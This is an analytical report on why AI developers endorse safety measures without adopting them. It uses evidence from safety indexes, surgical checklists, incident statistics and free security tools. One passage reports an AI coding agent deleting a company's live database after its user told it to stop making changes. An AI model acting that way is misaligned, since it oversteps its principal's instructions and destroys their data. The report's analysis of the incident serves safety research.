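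One of the Index's main findings is that "safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior" at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. Most of the evidence concerns politics. Reviewers contrasted the public messages of Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, with Google's conduct on policy, which one reviewer called "largely uncooperative". They noted that Elon Musk had personally supported SB 1047, an earlier California AI safety bill, while his company xAI stayed largely silent on most policy questions. They also criticised OpenAI for opposing SB 53 and for changing its position on an Illinois bill within a month.

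A company can lobby against a safety law and still test its models thoroughly, so this finding is only indirect evidence about whether it uses a particular safety measure. It is better evidence that the person who agrees may not make the company's decisions. If Hassabis means what he says and Google acts otherwise, persuading him further would not change what Google does. Leaders may instead be saying what their audience wants to hear, and the Index does not show which explanation is correct.

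Other parts of the Index come closer to measuring actions that take time or staff. None of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model that the reviewers considered. Such a trial is a controlled experiment that measures how much a model increases people's ability to cause harm, and it requires time and participants. OpenAI told the institute that outside safety testing of a recent model finished only after staff across the company had begun using it. The institute also asked how many full-time technical staff each company had in its safety research teams. Of the five companies that returned the survey, only Z.ai gave a number, "10+". Headcount would be one of the simplest measures of such effort to track, but a sponsor who wants it will have to obtain it privately.

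Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) are the clearest case of developers agreeing to a safety measure without acting on it. Both were among the 16 companies that signed commitments on frontier AI safety at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and those commitments included developing a safety framework. Two years later, the Future of Life Institute reported in its Index that it had found no published framework from either company. That is too long for an ordinary planning delay, and writing a framework costs much less than training a model.

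The institute notes that Chinese developers may respond more to regulations and government standards than to voluntary pledges, and it credits Z.ai with some useful arrangements for responding to incidents, so Z.ai may have adopted measures without publishing the document. That explanation does not fit Mistral, a French company whose leaders, according to the Index, have consistently played down the risks. Mistral may have signed without ever agreeing.

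The overall grades are less useful than these details because reviewers used common grading scales but decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. Not every reviewer graded every area, either. The institute publishes only averages, so an outsider cannot tell whether a C reflects seven similar opinions or strong disagreement. Reviewers did differ on how to treat companies with no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers. Some saw this as a lack of evidence, while others counted it in the company's favour.

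The grades also combine what companies say with what they do. One indicator records whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, and another records whether it answered the institute's own survey. A company could therefore raise its grade a little by signing statements. To find agreement without action, it is better to sort the individual facts in the Index into statements and actions that require sacrifice, and to ignore the letter grades.

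### Developers who build on other companies' models

Most people who build AI products adapt a pre-trained model and put it into software, rather than training a large model themselves. In *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 such developers, surveyed another 86 and examined 874 cases from a public database of AI incidents. They concluded that developers were highly aware of safety but that their practices were often inadequate, particularly when they prepared a project and chose a model.

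The survey supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. Respondents rated the importance of eight safety concerns at between 4.21 and 4.56 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. They rated how far they followed eight safety practices at between 2.86 and 3.25, on a scale from 1 ("I don't do this at all") to 4 ("I prioritise this as a critical task"). Converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the averages are about 0.80 to 0.89 for importance and 0.62 to 0.75 for practice. The gap is moderate, and both sets of ratings are self-reported.

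The evidence for weak practice in the early stages comes from the interviews. Of the 18 developers, three described examining a dataset's contents, five described reading up on a model's risks, and three described working out what might be sensitive for the software's users. Others may have done these checks without mentioning them. Gao and colleagues limited the survey to practices that at least half the interviewees had mentioned, so they didn't ask the 86 respondents about these early checks.

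The incidents are weaker evidence than their number suggests. About half involved unreliable models, and 31% involved irresponsible or unintended use, which survey respondents had rated the least important of the eight concerns. But Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the people in the study did not necessarily build the systems in the database. The comparison may show that developers worry too little about misuse, but it cannot show that the study's participants neglected what they said they cared about.

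Developers can also agree that a model should be tested for bias without knowing how to do it. Survey respondents knew about the dangers, but 86% agreed that gaps in technical knowledge made safety work difficult. One interviewee complained that no metric could settle whether a model was safe enough. Others tested safety by trying a few questions and reading the answers. A course on how to run the tests might help people like these, but a talk on why safety matters would not address the cause. Sponsors who poll developers should therefore ask separately whether they accept the case for a measure and whether they could carry it out now.

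Asking developers directly which obstacle matters most may not help much. Besides the knowledge gap, 83% of respondents agreed that they lacked people, 79% that safety policies were hard to interpret, and 74% that they lacked money or time. Even for the obstacle with the least support, that safety measures can reduce performance, 64% agreed. Because a majority agreed with each obstacle, their answers don't show which one actually holds them back.

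Company policy required one interviewee to encrypt datasets before transferring them. Another worked in a small team whose members had agreed verbally not to take devices holding sensitive data out of the office, but nobody enforced the agreement. Both teams saw the danger. Two people are far too few to show whether this difference is typical, but if it is, a sponsor would do better to help small teams adopt and enforce a rule than to warn them again about leaks. This applies only partly to frontier developers, which usually have specialists and written policies already. The rule they lack is more likely to be one that lets those specialists delay a release.

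## Documentation grows while incident rates stay flat

A government can order every developer to write and publish such a rule. An official can check within minutes that the document exists, but finding out whether the developer follows it when a launch is due takes much longer, and the developer holds most of the evidence.

Suppose a law makes the six developers from the training example publish a policy on pre-release cyber testing. Each publishes a policy of about 40 pages on time, but the number of break-ins involving their models stays the same over the next year. The law's drafters assumed that developers skip the test because they lack a settled procedure or because outsiders cannot see them skip it. If developers mainly skip it because nobody in the company has the authority to delay a launch, publishing a policy does not fix that. But break-ins could also stay level because the test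 does little to prevent them, or because a year is too short for a decline to show.

### How a company can comply without changing its work

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described the mechanism in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because regulators, funders and the public expect them, whether or not the structures help with the work. A company loses trust if it lacks an expected policy, and loses money if the policy interferes with production. It can avoid both by keeping the policy separate from the work, which is called decoupling. Meyer and Rowan added that decoupled organisations tend to avoid inspecting their work closely, because an inspection would show that the work doesn't follow the policy.

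Documentation can grow without reducing incidents even when everyone acts in good faith and does their job. A policy team can write a safety document and a lawyer can approve it while the release team keeps its old schedule, because nobody is responsible for moving the launch.

Outside audits may miss the gap too. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power observed that auditors often examine an organisation's system for controlling its work instead of the work itself. An auditor of the six developers might confirm that each has a procedure for the cyber test, a named owner and a signed form for every release, without learning whether the test could have found anything.

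Paperwork can also make things worse by taking up time. *Safety clutter* (Rae, Provan and colleagues, 2018) uses its title term for procedures, documents and roles that people maintain in the name of safety but that don't make the actual work safer. Clutter accumulates when, for instance, two rules require the same thing, or people apply a rule meant for dangerous jobs to harmless ones. It seldom shrinks, because a manager who abolishes a form risks being blamed for the next accident.

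A sponsor can often tell decoupling from clutter by talking to the testers. They barely know a decoupled policy, because it has never affected them, but they know clutter well and can say how many hours a week it takes up. If the policy is clutter, another reporting requirement would probably reduce the amount of testing.

### Surgical checklists in Ontario

Hospitals provide an unusually well-measured case of more paperwork without a clear fall in harm. In 2009, a study in eight cities reported that a 19-item World Health Organization checklist had cut surgical complications from 11.0% to 7.0% and deaths in hospital from 1.5% to 0.8%. Surgical teams using the checklist pause before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the expected blood loss. From July 2010, Ontario, Canada, required its hospitals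 to report publicly how often they used a checklist.

*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared two three-month periods at 101 hospitals, one ending three months before each hospital introduced its checklist and the other beginning three months after. The hospitals reported using the checklist in 92% of operations from April to June 2010 and in at least 98% in every later reporting period.

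| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 109,341 | 106,370 |
| Deaths in hospital or within 30 days | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications within 30 days | 3.86% | 3.82% |
| Unplanned return to the operating room | 1.94% | 1.78% |
| Readmission within 30 days | 3.11% | 3.14% |
| Emergency department visit within 30 days | 10.44% | 10.55% |

The percentages are adjusted for differences between the patients in the two periods. Of the outcomes in the table, only returns to the operating room changed by more than chance would easily explain. Deep-vein clots and the need for a ventilator became more common. No single hospital had a statistically significant change in deaths. Six had significantly fewer complications, and three had significantly more.

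The surgeon Atul Gawande, whose team helped to develop the checklist, replied that many surgical teams were probably not using it. In *When checklists work and when they don't*, he objects that Ontario's programme did not include team training, local adaptation of the checklist or tracking of real use. The 98% figure was the hospitals' own, and a coordinator, often a nurse in the room, decided whether the team had completed the checklist. British hospitals had also reported almost universal adoption, but observers there saw teams follow the critical elements in only 9% of cases. Urbach and colleagues accept that poor adherence may explain the result, and cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed a compulsory checklist for only 39% of operations.

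Gawande also thought the study came too soon. He told Global News that nobody would judge a seatbelt change after three months. He cited the US Veterans Administration, which gave teams at 74 hospitals a day of training and saw deaths begin to fall after three months, then keep falling each quarter for a year. This objection is weaker than the one about real use, because Urbach and colleagues also tried longer intervals and got similar results.

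In a later article, *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach and colleagues complained that few critics had considered the simpler explanation that the checklist does not do much. Hospitals had already been marking surgical sites and checking identities for years, and monitoring patients' oxygen for decades. The benefit reported in 2009 was larger than the combined effect of the checklist's parts. It also came from a before-and-after comparison without a control group, a design that often exaggerates benefits.

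The two sides also disagreed about whether the study was large enough. Urbach and colleagues said that more than 200,000 operations provided enough data, while Gawande called the study underpowered. Both have a point, because they had different effects in mind. The odds of death after the checklist was introduced were 0.91 times the odds before, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03. That interval excludes anything like the halving of deaths in the 2009 study, but not the 18% reduction that Gawande reports for the Veterans Administration.

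Scotland introduced the surgical checklist over several years, with local champions and continuous monitoring. A 2019 study by Ramsay and colleagues, summarised in *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, linked the checklist there to a 36.6% relative fall in surgical deaths. Mortality fell by 0.069 percentage points a year during the introduction, compared with 0.003 before, and patients who did not have surgery showed no such improvement. This favours Gawande's view that how a checklist is introduced matters, but the checklist was one part of a national safety strategy, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to it. Results elsewhere are mixed, according to *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist*, a review of 25 studies.

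We can't tell from Ontario's data whether teams ignored the checklist or used it to little effect, because nobody observed the operations. If teams had really used the checklist 98% of the time, an observer at 30 operations would have expected to see about one without it. Finding 20 without it would have pointed to a decoupling of records from practice before the mortality results were available.

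Public reporting makes sense when hospitals neglect a checklist because nobody is looking. But if surgeons skip it because they think it is pointless, public reporting mainly gives them a reason to have somebody tick the box. An AI developer's release process is like surgery in that a team must stop at a fixed point to check something when everyone wants to carry on. The comparison is weaker when it comes to measuring results, because Ontario's hospitals had more than 700 deaths to count in each period, while a sponsor of AI safety measures may have only a handful of serious incidents.

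### More documents from AI developers

AI developers have produced safety documents quickly. At least twelve companies had a safety framework by November 2025, and over half of them had announced theirs that year, according to Bengio and colleagues' 2025 update. Their 2026 report adds that at least 20 developers had published risk management reports under the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, and that more than two dozen companies had signed the EU's Code of Practice.

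It is unknown whether any of this has made AI safer. Bengio and colleagues are uncertain how effective safety frameworks are, because that depends on how well companies carry them out and no standardised external audits exist. They also consider it too early to judge the new laws in Europe, South Korea and California.

The 2025 update cites some evidence that bears more directly on decoupling. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) analysed 20 organisations in the Hiroshima scheme and found that few systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real-world outcomes. Bengio and colleagues also cite research finding that even leading firms often have no system for connecting incidents to their safety documents. In such a firm, an incident can happen without anyone asking which written safeguard should have stopped it. Meyer and Rowan would expect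 this of a decoupled organisation, but a young safety team that has not yet built the system would look the same.

The content of the frameworks is easier to assess than their effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who oversees the process. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without new science.

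Governance had the widest gap between the median (20%) and the best existing practice (75%). The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. These arrangements would let someone insist on a test when a launch is due. Their absence from the documents fits the idea that developers often skip safety measures mainly because nobody has that authority, although a company may grant it without writing it down.

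Stelling and colleagues scored companies' promises rather than their conduct, but the wording of a promise affects whether anyone can detect a gap between the two. Most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. Observers can't find that a company broke such a promise, because no conduct could break it.

The law may encourage vague frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that under SB 53, California's transparency law, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, and that what counts as a violation remains unclear. A company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that the safest framework is one that promises little. A sponsor should therefore check how specific the new documents are as well as count them, and keep dated copies because companies revise them.

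Companies can also publish more documents without disclosing more. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, gave AI companies an average of 40 points out of 100 for openness about their models, down from 58 the year before. Part of the drop may come from a harder test, because the index added new indicators and companies.

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated hiring tools to get a yearly independent audit for race and gender bias and to post the results. Wright, Muenster and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), examined 391 employers and found that 18 had posted an audit. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their software, so a missing audit does not prove a violation. In almost all the posted audits, the tools passed a common rule-of-thumb test for discrimination. The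 tools may have been fair, or employers with bad results may have decided the law did not apply to them.

Ontario's paperwork was nearly complete, though perhaps empty, while New York employers produced hardly any. The New York result is closer to an implementation failure, and it is little evidence of whether publishing audits would reduce bias if employers had to do it. A sponsor who counts documents should first find out who decides which companies must produce them.

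### What the incident counts include

Published counts of AI incidents have been rising rather than staying flat. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, using the public AI Incident Database, gives 233 incidents for 2024, 56% more than for 2023. This rise doesn't show whether safety frameworks are working. Most frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and highly autonomous models, and Bengio and colleagues point out that they pay less attention to problems such as sexual deepfakes. A count made up largely of deepfakes and scams could keep rising even if every framework worked perfectly.

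The definition of an incident also matters. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) counts only events that directly or indirectly cause harm, such as injury, disrupted infrastructure, violated rights or lost property. If an AI agent got past a company's access controls but did no damage, the event would not count, although it would interest anyone studying those controls. Before launch, a sponsor should write down which kinds of events the safety measure is meant to prevent, and count only those.

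Few governments collect such figures reliably. A World Internet Conference assessment of 24 countries found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Public databases rely heavily on the press, so they tend to miss events inside companies that journalists don't hear about.

### How many incidents it takes to see a fall

Even an accurate count of incidents goes up and down by chance. If incidents happen independently at a steady average rate, the number in a given period follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. A developer that averages 10 incidents a month will often have 7 in one month and 13 in another with no change in safety.

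To work out how much data a sponsor needs, let λ be the number of incidents expected in a period before the intervention. Let q be the fraction that remains afterwards, so q is 0.7 if the true rate falls by 30%. An equally long period after the intervention should contain qλ incidents.

The calculation is simpler with square roots, because the square root of a Poisson count has a variance of about ¼ whatever the mean, provided the mean is not very small. The difference between the two square roots therefore has an expected value of about

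√λ − √(qλ) = √λ × (1 − √q)

and a standard deviation of √(¼ + ¼), or about 0.71.

A two-sided test at the 5% level treats a difference as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of passing that mark, the expected difference must lie a further 0.84 standard deviations beyond it, which makes 2.80 in total:

√λ × (1 − √q) = 2.80 × √½ ≈ 1.98

Squaring both sides and rearranging gives

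λ = 3.92 / (1 − √q)²

For a 30% fall, √0.7 is 0.837, so λ is 3.92 / 0.163², or about 147. The table gives the results for other falls.

| True fall in the incident rate | Incidents expected in the first period | Length of each period at ten incidents a month |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 16 | Under 2 months |
| 50% | 46 | About 5 months |
| 30% | 147 | About 15 months |
| 20% | 352 | About 3 years |
| 10% | About 1,490 | About 12 years |

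To detect a 30% fall from ten incidents a month, the sponsor needs about two and a half years of records, half from before the intervention and half from after it. A single developer with one serious incident a month would need nearly four years of records from each period to detect even a halving.

Real incidents also cluster, because one flaw in a popular model can produce a dozen break-ins within a week. If clustering makes the variance of the count twice its mean, the sponsor needs twice as many incidents, or about 294, to detect a 30% fall.

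The same formula applies to the dispute over Ontario. The hospitals had about 765 deaths in the first period, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 14%. The recorded fall was about 9%. A benefit of that size would save many lives across a province, but the study was likely to miss it.

A sponsor with too few incidents can still report a range. Suppose the six developers had 60 relevant break-ins in the six months before the law and 54 in the six months after. The ratio is 0.9, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 0.62 to 1.30, so the true rate could have changed by anything from a 38% fall to a 30% rise. That range is too wide to show either that the rate stayed flat and the policies failed, or that it improved by 10%. The records count against the law only if the interval excludes the fall that its sponsor predicted.

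### When a level count hides a real change

Many safety laws require developers to report incidents as well as write policies, and better reporting raises the recorded count. Suppose the true number of incidents falls from 100 to 70 a year while the share that developers report rises from 40% to 60%. The recorded number then rises from 40 to 42, even though actual incidents have fallen by 30%.

To compare incident rates before and after a new reporting rule, a sponsor can count events that would have come to light without it, such as break-ins that victims discover themselves. The sponsor can also check how each incident became known. If developers report twice as many incidents themselves while outsiders discover fewer, safety has probably improved. A count that falls right after the rule takes effect is more suspect, because staff who expect punishment may stop recording what they see.

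Growing use can also hide an improvement. If break-ins stay at ten a month while use of the models doubles, the rate per use has halved. The World Internet Conference cites official European figures showing that the share of businesses using AI rose across industries between 2023 and 2025. Hospitals deal with the same problem by dividing infections by the time patients are at risk. In 108 Michigan intensive care units that followed a protocol for inserting catheters, bloodstream infections fell from an average of 7.7 per 1,000 catheter-days to 1.4 within 18 months, according to The Incidental Economist's *Why didn't checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?*.

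Catheter-days work well as a denominator because each one carries some risk of infection. AI has no agreed equivalent. Dividing break-ins by the number of chatbot messages would make safety seem to improve whenever people sent more harmless messages, such as requests for recipes. For break-ins by AI agents, a better denominator is the hours agents spend with permission to run code or change other systems. Usually only developers have that figure, so a sponsor should ask for it when the intervention begins.

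A sponsor with too few serious incidents to measure may be tempted to count minor ones instead, but a fall in minor incidents signals a fall in serious ones only where the two share causes. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, proposed that for each major workplace injury there are 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. Many managers concluded that reducing small accidents would reduce disasters in proportion. In 2005 an explosion killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery after a tower was overfilled with fuel, a hazard that precautions against falls and cuts, such as handrails and gloves, do not address. An independent panel under James Baker found that BP had relied on personal injury rates, which had given it a misleading picture of the risk of such an explosion.

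In AI, minor incidents can also be a poor guide to serious ones. A drop in a chatbot's rude answers is no evidence that its weights are harder to steal. Minor incidents are useful when they are early stages of a serious one. For example, an agent that tries to reach a forbidden system and fails has taken the first step of a break-in, so the number of blocked attempts is informative as long as the monitoring stays the same.

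A long period without a serious incident is weaker evidence than it seems. If the true rate is μ a month, the chance of no incidents in n months is e^(−μn), which falls to 5% when μn is about 3. Two years without a serious incident are therefore compatible with a true rate of 3/24 a month, or one every eight months.

### Quicker measures of whether the work has changed

Incidents accumulate slowly, so a sponsor needs a measure that changes sooner. The six developers in the example make about 20 releases in six months. Suppose that, according to their logs, they finished the cyber test ahead of three of 20 releases in the six months before the law and three of 20 in the six months after it. If the law had raised the true share of releases tested in time to one half, the chance of seeing three or fewer would be about 0.13%, treating the releases as independent. They are not fully independent,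 so the real chance is higher, but the sponsor still learns far more from six months of releases than from six months of break-ins.

The test log is a process measure. It records whether people do the work, so there is no need to wait for the harm that the work should prevent. Other measures can also stand in for incidents, but each can mislead.

| Process measure | What it can reveal within months | When it misleads |
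|---|---|---|
| Releases with a completed test, taken from computer logs | Whether the written rule governs launches | Staff shorten the test, or label risky releases as minor updates |
| Critical steps that an outside observer sees staff carry out | Whether people do what they sign for | Staff take more care while the observer is there |
| Tests that lead to a fix, a restriction or a delay | Whether results affect decisions | Models become safer, so there is less to find |
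| Deliberately planted faults that the testers catch | Whether the test can find a real problem | The faults are too easy, or staff know they are coming |
| Incidents that lead to a changed safeguard within a month | Whether the company connects events to its policy | Staff close cases by rewording the policy |

For the last measure, the change should make the incident harder to repeat. In July 2025 an AI agent on an online coding platform deleted a company's live database after its user had told it to stop making changes. According to the World Internet Conference, the platform responded by separating the databases developers experiment on from those in live use. Adding a paragraph to a responsible-use policy would have increased the documentation but left the next customer's data exposed.

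Process measures are much less useful when the people being judged supply the figures, and Ontario's 98% may be an example. The data should come from machines or independent observers where possible. If a developer has to report on itself, the sponsor can ask for the dated test records behind a few randomly chosen releases.

An average completion rate can mislead even when the records are accurate. At the Dutch hospital, the odds of death fell by 77% among patients whose teams completed the whole checklist and rose by 57% among those whose teams did not complete it at all. In their later article, Urbach and colleagues attribute much of that difference to selection, because staff most often skip the checklist in emergencies, when patients are already in greater danger. An AI developer may likewise finish its tests on small updates and skip them on the flagship model it is rushing to release.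 A completion rate of 80% would then hide the missing tests on the most important releases, so the sponsor should report major releases separately.

A process measure also doesn't show whether the process works. If Urbach and colleagues are right that surgical teams already did much of what was on the checklist, even perfect completion would have saved few lives. Before pressing developers to adopt a written procedure, a sponsor can go through it line by line with the people who test models and mark the steps they don't already take. If there are only two, those are the ones to track. If neither has much to do with how the incidents happen, a flat incident rate is unsurprising.

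## Free or subsidised tools that nobody uses

Developers may skip a safety measure because they lack the software for it or can't pay for the computing time. A sponsor can test this explanation by supplying both. If these were the only obstacles to running the cyber test, developers should start running it at their next release. None of the foundation's eight developers in the opening example did so.

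Take-up is the share of those offered a tool or service who use it in real work. Low take-up is evidence against the diagnosis only if the offer removed the obstacle, and a free tool may not do so, because it still takes engineers' time to install and lawyers' time to approve. High take-up can also mislead. If five of the eight developers replaced a good test of their own with the foundation's, take-up would be 63%, but the number of models tested would not rise.

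### Four tests from growth diagnostics

Economists have a similar problem with poor countries, which may lack schools, roads, credit and electricity all at once. They use a method called growth diagnostics to find which shortage is holding the economy back now. *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008) describes how to apply the method, and offers a way of thinking rather than a step-by-step manual. *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* (Santos and Hani, 2021) adapts the method's four tests to check whether a country is short of skills. The tests also work for a safety tool.

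| If something is the binding constraint | Question about a safety tool | Answer that counts against lack of the tool |
|---|---|---|
| It is expensive | What did developers spend on a substitute before the free tool came out? | Nothing |
| More of it improves the result | Did developers that received the tool begin to test more? | They test no more than developers still waiting for it |
| People try to work around the shortage | How did testers manage without the tool? | They never tried to |
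| Those who need it least do best | Do developers adopt safety measures that need no special tool? | They skip those as well |

Chiapas, Mexico's poorest state, is a good example of the first test. The average worker there had 2.2 fewer years of schooling than the average Mexican worker in 2010, but more schooling alone would probably not have fixed whatever was keeping wages down. Employers who are short of educated workers should be paying well for them. Instead, workers in Chiapas earned 35.8% less than workers elsewhere in Mexico with the same schooling, experience, gender and ethnic origin, and lower school quality did not explain the gap.

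When a tool is free, the sponsor can't use its price to judge how much developers want it. Santos and Hani point out the same problem with subsidised electricity, where the bill no longer reflects how scarce power is. Economists then estimate a shadow price, which is what buyers would be willing to pay. For the cyber test, the sponsor can look at how much developers spent on contractors, or how many weeks their engineers spent building something similar. If they spent neither money nor time, they probably didn't feel much need for a tool.

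For the second test, Santos and Hani compare countries over several decades. Ghana expanded its schooling greatly after 1970, but its income per person stagnated. Thailand ended up with less schooling than Ghana, but its income rose massively. The two countries differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove much. A sponsor with eight developers can make a fairer comparison by giving the tool to four of them, chosen at random, six months before the others. Eight is a small sample, but choosing at random keeps the sponsor from giving the tool first to the keenest developers.

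The third test needs some care, because a tester with a home-made substitute may or may not still need a tool. One who has patched together a script from academic code probably needs something better, while one whose company has spent a year building its own system may have needed a tool once but doesn't now. The sponsor should therefore ask how well the substitute works.

Santos and Hani call the fourth test "Camels and Hippos". A desert has camels rather than hippos because camels need less water, and a country short of skills should likewise have more industries that can do without them. If developers mainly lack tools, they should do well on safety measures that don't need tools. Internal audit needs people and authority more than software, yet most of the safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored got zero for it. This is some evidence against a lack of tools being the general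 obstacle, although the scores reflect what the companies wrote rather than what they did.

The sponsor should apply the same tests to time and authority to see which shortage limits developers most. If testers work through the weekend to finish before a launch, they are making up for a lack of time, and another free tool may just give them more to do.

### Free insulation in Michigan

The best evidence on how people respond to a free offer comes from home insulation. The US government's Weatherization Assistance Program pays for insulation and new windows and furnaces in low-income homes. Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram (2015), in *Are the Non-Monetary Costs of Energy Efficiency Investments Large?*, studied take-up among more than 30,000 Michigan households that appeared to qualify. Participating homes received improvements worth over $5,000 on average. The energy savings were worth about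 $1,500 to $3,600 per household, depending on how long the improvements lasted and how heavily one discounts future savings.

The researchers randomly chose about a quarter of the households for a campaign encouraging them to apply. Staff, many of them hired locally, made almost 7,000 home visits. The campaign also included 23,500 automated calls and more than 15,000 door hangers and postcards. Staff then made about 9,000 phone calls and 2,700 further visits to help people with the application, which required utility bills, proof of earnings and the deeds to the home. All this cost about $450,000, or more than $1,000 for each home that received the work.

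| | Not encouraged | Encouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Spoke to campaign staff in person | None | Almost two-thirds |
| Applied | 2% | 15% |
| Received the improvements | Under 1% | Almost 6% |

The campaign increased take-up at least fivefold, so the paperwork or not knowing about the programme had evidently held some households back. But about 94% of the encouraged households still went without a free retrofit. A sponsor should report both figures, since either one alone would be true but incomplete.

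Fowlie and colleagues suggest that the remaining trouble may have outweighed the expected benefit for most households. People still had to deal with staff, meet contractors and live with builders in the house. The experiment did not separately test this explanation, and some households may not have believed the offer.

Some households may have applied and not received the work even though they still wanted it, because the local agencies screened applicants and gave priority to groups such as elderly people and families with children. Similarly, if a sponsor can send only one engineer to install a tool, developers may have to queue, and the sponsor may mistake the queue for lack of interest.

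The Michigan study is good evidence that making something free can leave the main obstacle in place, but its 6% figure shouldn't be used as a forecast for AI developers. A large developer has engineers and lawyers who can handle an installation that would overwhelm a household. On the other hand, the households would have kept the savings from insulation themselves, while much of the benefit from safer AI goes to people outside the company.

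### Security keys for software maintainers

Software security is closer to AI safety, because the people who receive the tools are software developers and the harm from skipping them falls largely on others. In 2022 the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public store of packages for the programming language Python, began to require two-factor login (a second proof of identity besides a password) for its most important projects. These were the top 1% by downloads, more than 3,500 projects. PyPI offered their maintainers 4,000 free security keys donated by Google, small devices that plug into a computer and supply the second proof.

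PyPI's page on the offer does not give the number of keys maintainers claimed, so it cannot count as a case of low take-up. Even a low number would have been hard to interpret. Each person could get only two keys, which shipped to only 11 countries, and the offer closed on 1 October 2022. At first it also excluded anyone who already used two-factor login. A maintainer excluded for this reason complained in a forum discussion, *Fishing attempt ("[PyPi] Package Validation")*, and PyPI lifted the restriction. A post there also reported that the promotional code failed until the buyer set the quantity to two. If many maintainers had given up at that point, the low take-up would have been an implementation failure.

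PyPI also accepted codes from a free authentication app, though it considered keys more secure. The price of a key may therefore have stopped maintainers from using the safest form of two-factor login, but it can hardly explain why they used none.

A free key could not resolve one maintainer's objection. Talk Python's *Python Packaging and PyPI in 2022* (2022), a podcast episode with a published summary, reports that the maintainer of a package called atomicwrites deleted it and uploaded it again to escape the "critical" label. This broke software that relied on older versions, which PyPI had to restore. The summary describes a conflict over maintainers' autonomy. The maintainer was one person among thousands, but a sponsor who hears "this isn't my job" from several developers should stop looking for a cheaper tool.

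Requirements have produced clearer results. GitHub, the largest host of shared code, began to make two-factor login compulsory in March 2023. GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024) reports that nearly 95% of the code contributors who received the requirement in 2023 turned on two-factor login. They were evidently able to, so inability can't have been what held most of them back. GitHub also did a good deal of research and design work to make the change easy, so the requirement may not be the only cause of the high uptake.

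Free tools spread well when they save people work. PyPI's "trusted publishing" lets a project's automated systems upload new versions without anyone storing a long-lived, password-like token. Ingram (2025), in *PyPI in 2025*, reports that more than 50,000 projects use it and that it accounts for over 20% of uploads. Sigstore, a free service for signing software so others can check its origin, lets developers sign with an account they already have instead of managing secret keys. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) reports 46 million signatures within 13 months of Sigstore's release. Neither tool was randomly assigned, and most PyPI uploads still don't use trusted publishing. Still, the pattern fits the one in Michigan, where the trouble people expected seems to have mattered as much as the price.

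Money can also help when it pays for people's time. GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026) describes a fund that gave $670,000 to 67 open-source projects, an average of $10,000 each, along with support for security work. Volunteers maintain many open-source projects. GitHub reports that 99% of the funded projects finished the programme with its core security features switched on. That figure comes from the sponsor and covers only projects that agreed to take part, and some may switch the features off later. Still, a sponsor whose free tool goes unused could try paying for a tester's time before building a second tool.

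### Free tests for AI models

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, publishes free software called Inspect for running safety tests. AI companies have released tools too, such as Anthropic's Petri, which uses one model to probe another for bad behaviour in simulated conversations. We do not know how often frontier developers run either tool on a model before release, because they can run open-source software on their own machines without telling anyone. Neither tool is therefore evidence for or against a diagnosis of why developers skip safety measures.

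Software signing is an older field than AI safety, but *Establishing Provenance Before Coding* (2024) notes that concrete measurements of adoption are missing there too, even though companies and governments have publicly backed the new signing tools. A sponsor of an AI safety tool should therefore agree with developers on how to count its use before handing it over.

Testing by a government institute should be easier to count, because the institute takes part in every test. But the take-up rate also depends on how many developers received an offer. Wang and colleagues found that two of 16 companies had agreements for direct testing by the US institute. These figures don't give a take-up rate, because several of the 16 don't train frontier models and the study didn't record which companies the institute had approached.

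### Where developers drop out

A single take-up figure doesn't show where in the process developers stopped. The sponsor can find out with a take-up funnel, which is a count of how many developers reach each of four stages.

| Stage | Evidence to ask for | What a large drop before this stage suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Heard of it | A tester can explain what the tool does | The sponsor told too few people, or the wrong ones |
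| Tried it | A finished run on a practice model | Installation is a nuisance, or the testers see no need for the tool |
| Ran it on a real model | A dated record of a run on an unreleased model | The tool fits badly, the company fears a leak, or testers lack time or access |
| Let the result affect a release | A fix, restriction or delay after a worrying result | Nobody can insist on a change, or results arrive too late |

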